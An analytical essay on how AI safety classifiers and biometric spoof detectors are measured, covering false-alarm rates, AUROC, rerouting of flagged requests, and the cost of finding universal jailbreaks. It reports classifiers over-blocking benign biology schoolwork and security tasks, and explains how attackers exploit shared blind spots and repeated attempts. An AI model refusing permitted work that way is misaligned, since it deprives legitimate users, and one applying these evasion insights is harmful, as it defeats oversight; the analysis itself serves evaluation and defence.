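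Setting a separate threshold for each category only works if the detector assigns threats to the right category. In LatchBio's test, Llama Guard 4 labelled most of the biological threats it caught as "Code Interpreter Abuse". A more sensitive threshold for biological weapons might not have helped with those, and an operator with a strict limit on false alarms about code could have let them through. Martin and Roger's cyber-trained model also flagged chemical harms, so a sensitive threshold chosen for cyberattacks would have blocked more chemistry content too.

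Changing a threshold also can't improve how well a detector ranks requests. If a general model scores many chemistry students above a real poisoner, the operator has to accept either the miss or all those false alarms. A general model is harder to retrain too, because new data for one category can shift the scores in every other, and the operator then has to recheck every threshold. With separate models, an operator can retrain the biology specialist and leave the others alone.

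A general detector with reliable scores for each category would therefore get most of the benefit. The remaining reasons to use a specialist would be better ranking at the threshold the operator uses and easier maintenance.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such thresholds. It is the average catch rate across all possible false-alarm rates:

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \big(1-m(a)\big)\,da$$

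Here $m(a)$ is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of $a$. False-alarm rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of the range, so they can contribute at most 0.001 to the result. A detector could have an AUROC of 0.999, as Fomin's best probe did on the random split, and catch nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

A detector with a much lower AUROC can therefore be more useful. Suppose detector A scores 60% of harmful requests above every harmless one and does no better than chance on the rest. Detector B scores every harmful request above 95% of harmless ones but below the other 5%. The table shows how both would perform on the 10 million requests a day from the first example.

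| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught with 10,000 false alarms | Caught with 500,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 60 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| B | 0.95 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Detector B is plausible. An operator would get it if 5% of traffic were biology coursework and the detector rated all of it as more dangerous than a carefully worded question about weapons. Almost any operator would prefer A, even though B has the higher AUROC.

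F1 has a different weakness. Its score depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. The detector from the first example would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that was half harmful and about 0.02 on its live traffic.

Developers' reports would be more useful if they gave the miss rate for each harm at several fixed false-alarm rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If developers plot the full curve, a logarithmic scale for false alarms makes the lowest rates visible. For a system with several detectors, they also need to report error rates for all the detectors together, since users experience the combined errors.

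Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless data. If a detector flags none of $n$ harmless items, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is roughly $3/n$. A developer would therefore need about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms to support a claim of less than 0.01%. NIST had 21,218 genuine photos, which is plenty for a threshold that flags 1% of them, or 212 photos, but a threshold that flags 0.01% would depend on only two.

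### When a flag only switches the model

When Fable 5 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead of Fable 5. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8.

With rerouting, the user loses the difference between two answers in a false alarm, instead of the whole answer. Under the cost rule, a lower $C_{\text{false}}$ justifies flagging on weaker evidence, and Anthropic did flag more. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made that margin much larger than in any previous launch.

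Anthropic says these switches occur in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted but isn't a false-alarm rate. It is also a rate per session, and each additional request is another chance for a false alarm, much as each additional detector is. If flags fell at random, flags in 5% of sessions would mean about 0.1% of requests were flagged when sessions average 50 requests, but about 1% when they average five.

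In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the tradeoff. Thezvi argues that users who dislike being sent from Fable 5 back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise be using Opus 100% of the time, because Anthropic was never going to release the model to everyone without safeguards. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with an imprecise classifier, but it doesn't show that the thresholds were right. Thezvi also wants Anthropic to cut the 5% rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

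Rerouting doesn't always limit the disruption from a false alarm. According to Anthropic, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back, and if they do, the classifier may fire again because the original request is still there. Developers using the model's API have to set up automatic switching themselves; otherwise, a false alarm stops the request. One false alarm in a long automated job can therefore disrupt much more than one answer.

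The loss also depends on the user. A student who asks about cell division loses almost nothing when Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. A security researcher who chose Fable for its greater ability loses that advantage. Anthropic reports that Fable performs about as well as Opus on cybersecurity tasks, because its classifiers send that work to Opus.

### The burden on legitimate researchers

Suppose biology requests make up 1% of traffic and account for all of a detector's false alarms. If the detector's overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it flags about 10% of harmless biology requests. If those flags are independent, a biologist who sends 20 harmless requests in a session has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

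A small outside test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found much higher false-alarm rates. It gave Fable 5 the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
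| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the choice of subjects. The difference between high-school biology and virology could be luck, with only 15 questions each. But 15 blocks out of 15 is strong evidence that the classifier was blocking most ordinary biology schoolwork. The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where each block appeared as an error instead of a switch to Opus. Such an error can halt a larger job involving several AI agents.

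Some blocks were harder to explain. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Claude Code switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He said the context contained no files or code at the time. The classifiers also read stored memory, so references there to his work on infectious disease might have triggered the switch, but that is a guess.

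Requests to perform tasks seem to have triggered the security classifier more than factual questions did. It blocked none of the exam questions on computer security, which fits Anthropic's rule that widely taught security knowledge is benign. Yet *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French news report, says security researchers complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

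An official false-alarm rate would cover only part of this burden. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should allow benign work such as debugging, log analysis and reverse engineering malware, so a block there is a false alarm. They block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as part of the safety margin. "High-risk dual use" includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. Anthropic intends to block this group until it has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts, so blocking a penetration tester counts as a success for the classifier even when the tester has a signed contract and is doing nothing wrong.

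Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks considerably. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity made up roughly three quarters of them on Fable 5.1. Including earlier reductions, cybersecurity blocks appear to have fallen by about 84% and biology blocks by about 91% since Fable 5 launched. These totals are rough because Anthropic measured the changes in different ways. For example, it first described August's 85% reduction as applying to all biology-related switches, but later as applying to benign questions about elementary biology and medicine.

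An operator can also reduce blocks by raising the threshold and accepting more misses. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the classifiers or their rules must have become more precise. But all these figures are relative to an earlier version, so they don't give the share of a working biologist's requests that the classifiers still block, or the share of blocks that are correct.

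Better classifiers can't do much for researchers whose legitimate work looks the same as an attacker's. Anthropic addresses this through verification programmes that give approved organisations access to Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions. A suspicious request from a vetted vaccine laboratory is much less likely to be harmful than the same request from an anonymous account, so blocking it requires stronger evidence. But vetting leaves out people who can't easily prove who they are, such as independent researchers and students. When Fable 5.1 was released in September 2026, access to the corresponding Mythos model was limited to a set of US organisations.

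## What changes when attackers adapt

A detector's miss rate on a fixed set of attacks predicts its performance only if attackers keep using the same mix, and many won't. If a classifier blocks someone's request, they can reword it, open another account or try another company's model, and then stick with whatever works. A detector's average accuracy can be a very misleading guide to how well it will stop attackers who do this.

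### The weakest point

Suppose attackers have ten methods, all equally common. A general detector misses 5% of attacks by each method. A set of specialists misses 1% of attacks by nine of the methods and 30% by the tenth. The specialists' average miss rate is

$$\frac{9\times 1\% + 30\%}{10} = 3.9\%$$

so they beat the general detector in any test that gives the methods equal weight. But an attacker who knows about the tenth method gets past the specialists 30% of the time, six times as often as past the general detector.

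A small share of such attackers is enough to reverse the ranking. If a share $q$ of attackers use only the tenth method and the rest are spread evenly over all ten, the specialists' miss rate is $3.9\% + 26.1\% \times q$, which exceeds 5% once $q$ is above about 4%.

Attackers don't know at first that the tenth method is the specialists' weak point. An attacker who tries each method once has a 40% chance of at least one success against the general detector and a 36% chance against the specialists, so the specialists are slightly better against someone searching blindly. The specialists lose that advantage once someone finds the tenth method and tells other people.

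How much this matters depends on whether the ten types are methods or harms. An attacker can change methods at almost no cost, but someone who wants a nerve agent gains nothing from a weak insult detector. If $m_k$ is the miss rate for type $k$ and $h_k$ is the damage that a successful attack of that type does, an operator worried about the worst case should try to minimise

$$\max_k \; m_k h_k$$

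By this measure, missing 30% of insults and 1% of requests for nerve agents could be an excellent result. The example counts against specialists mainly when the poorly detected type is a way to disguise a serious request, or is a serious harm that no specialist covers. Some attackers can also switch between harms. Someone who wants to shut down a city might settle for a cyberattack if the chemistry classifier blocks their requests.

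### Boundaries and single points of failure

Specialist classifiers tend to be weakest at the edges of what they cover. An operator can make their coverage overlap, as Anthropic in effect did when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, which caused many false alarms. When Anthropic later rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, it checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. That check is important because every exemption creates a new boundary, and an attacker can try to disguise a harmful request as a permitted one.

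A general detector has fewer boundaries, but it is a single point of failure because a disguise that fools it might work for every harm it covers. With specialists, an attacker would have to fool a different detector for each harm.

Using separate specialists protects less against attackers than it seems to, because most attackers probably seek only one kind of harm. The specialist for that harm is then a single point of failure, just as a general detector would be. The operator gets a second check only by adding another detector that covers the same harm, which could be a general one.

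### Repeated attempts

If a detector misses a share $m$ of attacks and an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

If a classifier misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first flag closes the account, the attacker has to succeed on the first attempt, so the chance stays at 5%. The table applies this to the earlier example.

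| Detector and method of attack | 20 attempts allowed | First flag closes the account |
|---|---|---|
| General detector, any method | 64% | 5% |
| Specialists, one of the nine strong methods | 18% | 1% |
| Specialists, the weak method | 99.9% | 30% |

Even at their weakest point, specialists whose flags lead to account closure do better than a general detector that lets people keep trying after a flag. So the response to a flag can matter more than how broad the detector is.

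Few operators could close an account at the first flag. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a user who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of losing the account. Waiting for a third flag would cut that to 8%, while raising the attacker's chance of success from 5% to only 14%. But false alarms fall mostly on people in certain professions. A biologist whose requests were wrongly flagged 10% of the time would reach three flags after about 30 requests, so operators should probably have a person review an account before closing it.

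Attackers can also open new accounts. At a 5% miss rate and one attempt per account, they would need 20 accounts on average for one success. Closing accounts makes each attempt more work, especially if a new account requires a payment card or proof of identity, but it doesn't stop a persistent attacker.

Operators have responses between ignoring a request and closing an account. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Monitoring lets an operator collect weak evidence over many requests before acting on it. People can also investigate what the automated systems find. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic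 blocked them, although no law required it to.

### How independent are the attempts?

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The first two columns of figures below are from the tracker, for two models added in November 2026. The last two columns show what those rates would imply for 20 independent attempts.

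| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 20 attempts | Biological, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 69% | 72% |

Real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models, and reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. The 4,508 participants averaged about 1,260 attempts each. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8% chance, practically anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people (26%) did.

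Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages. Whether through skill or persistence, a fairly small group accounts for all the successes, with about 133 each. The success rate per attempt therefore probably overstates the danger from a typical amateur and understates the danger from an expert.

Repeating a prompt unchanged can sometimes work too. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A classifier with a fixed threshold should give the same text the same score every time, so this variation probably comes from the main model or from changes its developer has made.

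Failed attempts can also go unflagged. If the main model declines a request and no classifier fires, the operator may never look at the account, and the attacker can try again without consequence. An operator who wants to limit repeated attempts should count those refusals too.

### When a second detector helps

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of attacks and either can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing. In general, the pair misses

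$$m_1 \times r$$

where $m_1$ is the first detector's miss rate and $r$ is the share of the attacks it misses that the second one misses as well. An operator can measure $r$ by collecting attacks that beat the first detector and running the second on them. If the second misses 60% of those, the pair misses 3% of attacks, twelve times as many as the individual miss rates would suggest.

Adding more detectors doesn't solve this problem. If 1% of attacks fool every detector the developer can build, the combined miss rate can't fall below 1%, even if all the other misses are independent.

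| Number of detectors, each missing 5% | Attacks missed if all misses are independent | Attacks missed with a shared 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | Practically none | 1.00% |

When detectors share a blind spot, nearly all the benefit of adding more comes from the second. These figures are averages over a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who finds the blind spot gets through every time, however many detectors share it.

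Shared training data is an obvious cause of a blind spot like this. If the same language model writes the training examples for ten specialists, any disguise it never produces will be missing from all ten training sets. Developers also reuse lists of known jailbreaks, have one model label the data for several detectors, and fine-tune those detectors from the same starting model. The five experts in RouteGuard, for example, all began as copies of one small guard model. Specialists built this way might judge their separate subjects quite differently and still miss the same attack.

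A second detector should differ from the first in more than its random seed. Training it on different data would help, as would using a different starting model or a different kind of input, as Anthropic does when it pairs a probe with a text classifier. Using different developers may not be enough. Four companies' face spoof detectors, with their scores summed, still missed 10% of NIST's Type 4 attacks when looking for impersonation, probably because those attacks are hard to recognise.

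This suggests that a general detector would be most useful as a backup to specialists if it were trained on different data. One trained on the specialists' combined data would cover the gaps between their subjects, but would probably miss the same disguises that they all miss. It is hard to say how often deployed safety classifiers fail together, because developers rarely publish anything like $r$.

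### The price of breaking a model

A long weapons project requires many answers, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would almost certainly fail. But a jailbreak that works on one harmful request often works on others. Testers call a jailbreak universal if it works on most harmful requests, and some now measure a model's safeguards by how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

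FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four models in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built a toolkit that generates attacks automatically and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

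| Model | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains; $24 for cyber alone |

The gap between the strongest and weakest models is more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weaker models. Some used components anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

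The Grok figures also raise doubts about whether an attacker has to beat each specialist separately. An attack that worked in every domain cost only 2.4 times as much to find as one for cyber alone. The result covers Grok 4.5's safeguards as a whole, whatever detectors they include, but it suggests that a disguise that works in one subject often works in others.

The two models that resisted the attacks come from companies with dedicated biology classifiers. This is weak evidence for specialists, because the companies have also spent more than a year on other defences and FAR.AI didn't test the classifiers separately. FAR.AI also tested only the most dangerous subjects, which are the ones most likely to have a specialist classifier.

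*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the dollar figures are optimistic. They assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Once one attacker has paid to find a universal jailbreak, others can copy it for free until the developer fixes it. A model that costs $14,000 to break but takes a month to patch could therefore be less secure in practice than one that costs $5,000 to break and takes an hour to patch.

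Attackers can also use the least protected model that is capable enough for their purposes, which is why FAR.AI argues that security depends on the least protected frontier models available. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little against a request that Grok 4.5 would answer equally well. Safeguards matter most for help that only the most capable models can give.

### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On biological misuse, the experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the later one took them over 7 hours and required a new attack. They had still broken every system they had tested.

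FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict this. Those models are newer, and FAR.AI used an automated toolkit instead of experts who study one system and adapt to it.

The institute's best evidence on specialists comes from attacks on a single model. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's attacks, reports in a talk that his team took about 5 hours to break the model on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harms (Davies 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). He attributes the thirtyfold difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects.

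This is what a working specialist should look like, and it's also the unevenness critics warn about. Whether it's a good result depends on what the other harms are, since ten minutes is acceptable for rude jokes but not for serious cyberattacks.

Specialised monitors may not explain the whole difference. The UK AI Security Institute notes that some safeguards target one category and leave others much less protected, but also that harmful capabilities with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Biological weapons would therefore probably be among the better-defended subjects even under a single general detector. Protection also varied within subjects, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

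More capable models don't seem to have better safeguards automatically. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into it. A developer therefore can't rely on improvements in the main model's intelligence to protect subjects that have no specialist classifier.

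Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It is also a flawed measure of progress because attackers have improved along with the defences, so an hour of expert work in 2025 reflected more skill than an hour in 2023. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated wherever attackers are motivated.

### Bounties and disputed breaks

Developers also pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires the prompt to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Excluding flagged attacks makes sense if the operator would act on the flag. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, with GPT-5.6 included.

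The reward isn't an estimate of what an attack costs. A larger reward might mean the attack has become harder to find, or only that OpenAI wants more people to look for it. If nobody had claimed the reward after months of serious attempts, that would be good evidence of strong safeguards, but OpenAI hasn't announced an outcome and participants sign confidentiality agreements.

People also disagree about what counts as breaking a model. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattacks. Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim from that period. According to Kovacs of SecurityWeek, the company said some of the examples didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said a wider review of recent use had found no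 successful attempt to get genuinely dangerous content.

These claims and FAR.AI's result can all be true. A person can get a model to break one of its rules without getting anything useful for an attack, and a single useful answer isn't a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI also published its results about four weeks after Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards, so it may have tested the stronger version.

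The definition of a universal jailbreak has practical consequences. The US government kept Fable 5 off the market for two weeks over a reported jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic says developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It has proposed a framework for this and invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, Poireault reports.

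For now, the published costs of attacks are hard to compare because they define a successful attack differently. FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of the requests in a domain, OpenAI requires all five answers without a flag, and the UK institute requires answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The figures also go out of date because developers change safeguards after release. SecureBio tracked models from ten developers between early October and early November 2026. Most barely changed, but the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

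## Independent testing and certification of deployed detectors

Makers of spoof detectors had a similar problem, because nobody could compare their claims. The industry partly solved this by writing a common standard and paying accredited laboratories to test products against it. A bank buying a spoof detector can now ask for a laboratory's letter instead of relying on the vendor's own figures. Recent US government tests suggest that the letter is useful but covers less than a buyer might assume.

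### How a laboratory tests a spoof detector

The standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out how to run a test and report the errors. Because it requires a separate miss rate for each type of attack, a vendor can't hide poor results on masks behind good results on photos. But the standard has no pass mark, so no product can be "ISO certified". iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from a US laboratory that many vendors use, explains that NIST oversees the laboratory's accreditation and doesn't allow it or its clients to claim ISO certification. iBeta used the word "certification" until an audit in March 2019, and its letters now confirm "conformance" instead.

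iBeta therefore had to choose its own levels and pass marks, which appear in iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*. The levels depend on how much effort goes into an attack.

| Level | Time and skill | Typical fakes | Misses allowed | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours, no expertise | Photos and paper masks, up to $30 in materials | 0% | 15% |
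| 2 | 2 to 4 days, moderate expertise | Latex or resin masks, up to $300 | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | Up to 7 days, significant expertise | Hyper-realistic masks, with the lighting and surroundings arranged to suit | 5% | 10% |

For each type of attack, the testers aim to make 150 attempts and mix in 50 genuine presentations. Level 1 normally has six types, or 900 attacks, and Level 2 has five, or 750. Volunteers pose for the photos and sit for the casts, so the fakes are better than most impostors could make. The vendor can't choose the attacks. If a product asks people to smile or blink, the testers adapt the fakes to do so.

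Level 3 is new. By mid-July 2026, iBeta had listed letters for only three companies at that level.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, issues certificates. Under its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), a biometric component can be certified on its own or as part of a larger login device. According to iBeta, FIDO's test in 2022 used 14 types of attack and allowed up to 15% of attacks to succeed at the lower level and 7% at the higher one. To succeed in FIDO's test, an attack must pass as a particular enrolled person as well as look alive, so the limits aren't directly comparable with iBeta's. Still, a product with a certificate may have met a looser limit on missed attacks than one with a letter of conformance.

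### What a perfect score proves

iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) is a typical result. The testers attacked a face-recognition device 150 times with each of five types of fake, and none of the 750 attacks got through.

This doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. The $3/n$ limit for false alarms applies to misses too. If the true miss rate is $m$, a detector stops all of $n$ independent attacks with probability $(1-m)^n$, and setting that to 5% gives the limit:

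$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector misses none of 150 attacks of one type, the upper limit on its miss rate for that type is about 2%. To support a claim of less than 0.2%, the laboratory would need to run 1,500 attacks of each type without a miss. Pooling all 750 attacks gives a limit of 0.4%, but only for attackers who use the five types in equal proportions.

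Even an upper limit of 2% is optimistic because the attacks aren't fully independent. In iBeta's 2022 description, the 150 attacks of each type come from ten volunteers, 15 from each. A detector that catches a mask of someone's face once will probably catch it again. If all 15 attacks from each volunteer always had the same result, the test would amount to ten independent trials, and the upper limit would be 26%. The real limit is somewhere between 2% and 26%.

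*iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post on Biometric Update, reports that vendors can also retry twice after failing the readiness review and once after failing the formal test. A detector that misses 0.1% of attacks has a 41% chance of catching 900 in a row. One retry raises that to 65%, even if the product hasn't improved. The retry matters little for weak detectors, since one that misses 1% of attacks has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing even with it.

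The allowance for false alarms is a bigger concern. A product can pass Levels 1 and 2 while rejecting up to 15% of genuine users, and the Iris ID letter refers readers to a separate report for the actual figure. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* notes that many vendors don't publish theirs. If a bank buys a product that passed with 10% false alarms and then relaxes the threshold to avoid annoying customers, it is using a detector the laboratory never tested.

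### Homeland Security's tests

The US Department of Homeland Security ran a harder test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in 2025. It covered 6 active systems, which check a live user during capture, and 12 passive ones, which judge an image already taken. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, reports that 645 volunteers took part and that the attacks fell into three classes. Class A included printouts and screen replays, Class B included masks and cutout photos, and Class C required special hardware or more money.

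The published miss rate is strict because it covers only the worst subtype of attack within the worst class, as Incode, another vendor, explains. A system that missed 0% of three subtypes and 13% of a fourth would score 13%.

By this measure, only one of the 12 passive systems met the limit on misses, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks in its worst category and wrongly rejected about 0.5% of genuine users. The next-best passive system missed roughly 14% of attacks in its worst category. Three of the six active systems met the limit on misses, but only the one from Idemia Public Security also met all the other limits.

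Checking whether laboratory letters would have predicted these results requires knowing which company made each system. Homeland Security kept the names secret, but five companies have identified their entries. All five have Level 2 letters on iBeta's list that predate the results.

| Company | An iBeta Level 2 letter | Rally entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | December 2023 | Passive | Met every limit |
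| Idemia | November 2021 | Active | Met every limit |
| Identy.io | October 2025 | Active | Missed no attacks, but had slightly too many false alarms |
| Incode | January 2023 | Passive | Too many misses |
| Incode | January 2023 | Active | Met three of four limits |
| Aware | August 2020 | Passive | Too many misses |
| Aware | August 2020 | Active | Met the limit on false alarms, but not every limit |

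Five companies with letters entered seven systems, and two of the seven met every limit. The letters may cover different versions or products from those entered in the rally, and nobody outside the programme knows how many of the other 11 systems came from companies with letters. Companies that did badly had little reason to come forward, so the full results could be worse.

Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every Class C attack, the most sophisticated kind, but still exceeded the limit on missed attacks, so it must have missed too many of the simpler ones. Attack levels graded by effort describe how hard an attack is to carry out, which isn't always how hard it is to detect.

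*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) reports no false alarms in Identy.io's iBeta tests, but in the DHS rally the product's false-alarm rate was 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones. Both results could be accurate even if the product never changed. If a detector consistently rejects 6% of people, a test with ten volunteers has a 54% chance of including none of them.

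Incode says it passed iBeta's Level 3 with no errors of either kind within two or three months of the rally, after further work on its models. The product may have improved quickly, or the laboratory may not have used the kind of attack that caused trouble in the rally. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

An earlier Homeland Security programme, run from 2023 to 2025, found a similar spread. It tested 6 active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. One system missed 88% of printouts and screen replays, while the median system missed 2%. None of the active systems met the 3% limit for false alarms. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports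 that their rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%.

ID R&D made one of the two passive systems that stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. The company had held a Level 2 letter since 2020. But in NIST's 2023 trial, an algorithm from the same company missed 42% of two types of attack. The versions and conditions may have differed, but the difference in results is a good reason to check which attacks a perfect score covers.

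Customers have to pass other checks besides the spoof detector. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) describes how Homeland Security combined spoof detectors, face matchers and document checkers in 3,024 ways. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC concludes that compliance without independent evaluation gives no assurance of acceptable performance. SAIC sells independent evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures support the conclusion.

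### The same detectors in dim light

Detectors can also fail badly when nobody is attacking. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors on photos of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their detectors to flag 1% of genuine users.

The researchers compared three situations. In the first, a staff member guided the volunteer under office lighting. In the second, staff still helped, but the light was dim. In the third, the lighting was good and volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, as customers do at home. The table shows false-alarm rates for four of the detectors, each on its worst phone.

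| Detector | Office light | Dim light | Automatic selfie |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| C | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| G | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Detectors under 3%, of nine | 7 | 1 | 4 |

Detector C would have looked perfect in a well-lit laboratory, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14, compared with only 4% using a Samsung Galaxy S22. Howard and colleagues estimate that, across all nine detectors, dim light multiplied the odds of a false alarm by about four, which would raise a typical detector's false alarm rate from 1.4% to 5.4%.

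All nine vendors claimed to detect highly sophisticated attacks, and eight had customers using their product. The study doesn't name the vendors or report how many held laboratory letters, so it can't show whether a letter predicts steady performance in poor light. The study also included no attacks. But Howard and colleagues point out that false alarms can lead to misses. If customers can't log in at night, the operator will be tempted to loosen the threshold, which would let more attacks through in daylight too.

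### What a letter leaves out

A letter covers the version that the laboratory tested. iBeta has stressed that its confirmation doesn't extend to updates, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*. A product with several letters may therefore not have them all for the same version. Iris ID's Level 1 letter from July 2025 is for version 2.4.2 of its software, and its Level 2 letter from December is for version 2.5.3.

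It also covers only the attacks the laboratory tried on the device it used. In Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking*, the testing laboratory BixeLab makes this point about the growing number of Level 3 results.

The biggest omission is injected video, which bypasses the camera. ISO (2023) limits ISO/IEC 30107-3 to attacks at the capture device, so a product could stop every mask and photo and still accept a deepfake through a virtual webcam. Injection is also easier to scale, because an attacker who finds a way in can reuse it without making another mask.

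Standards for injection attacks are only now catching up:

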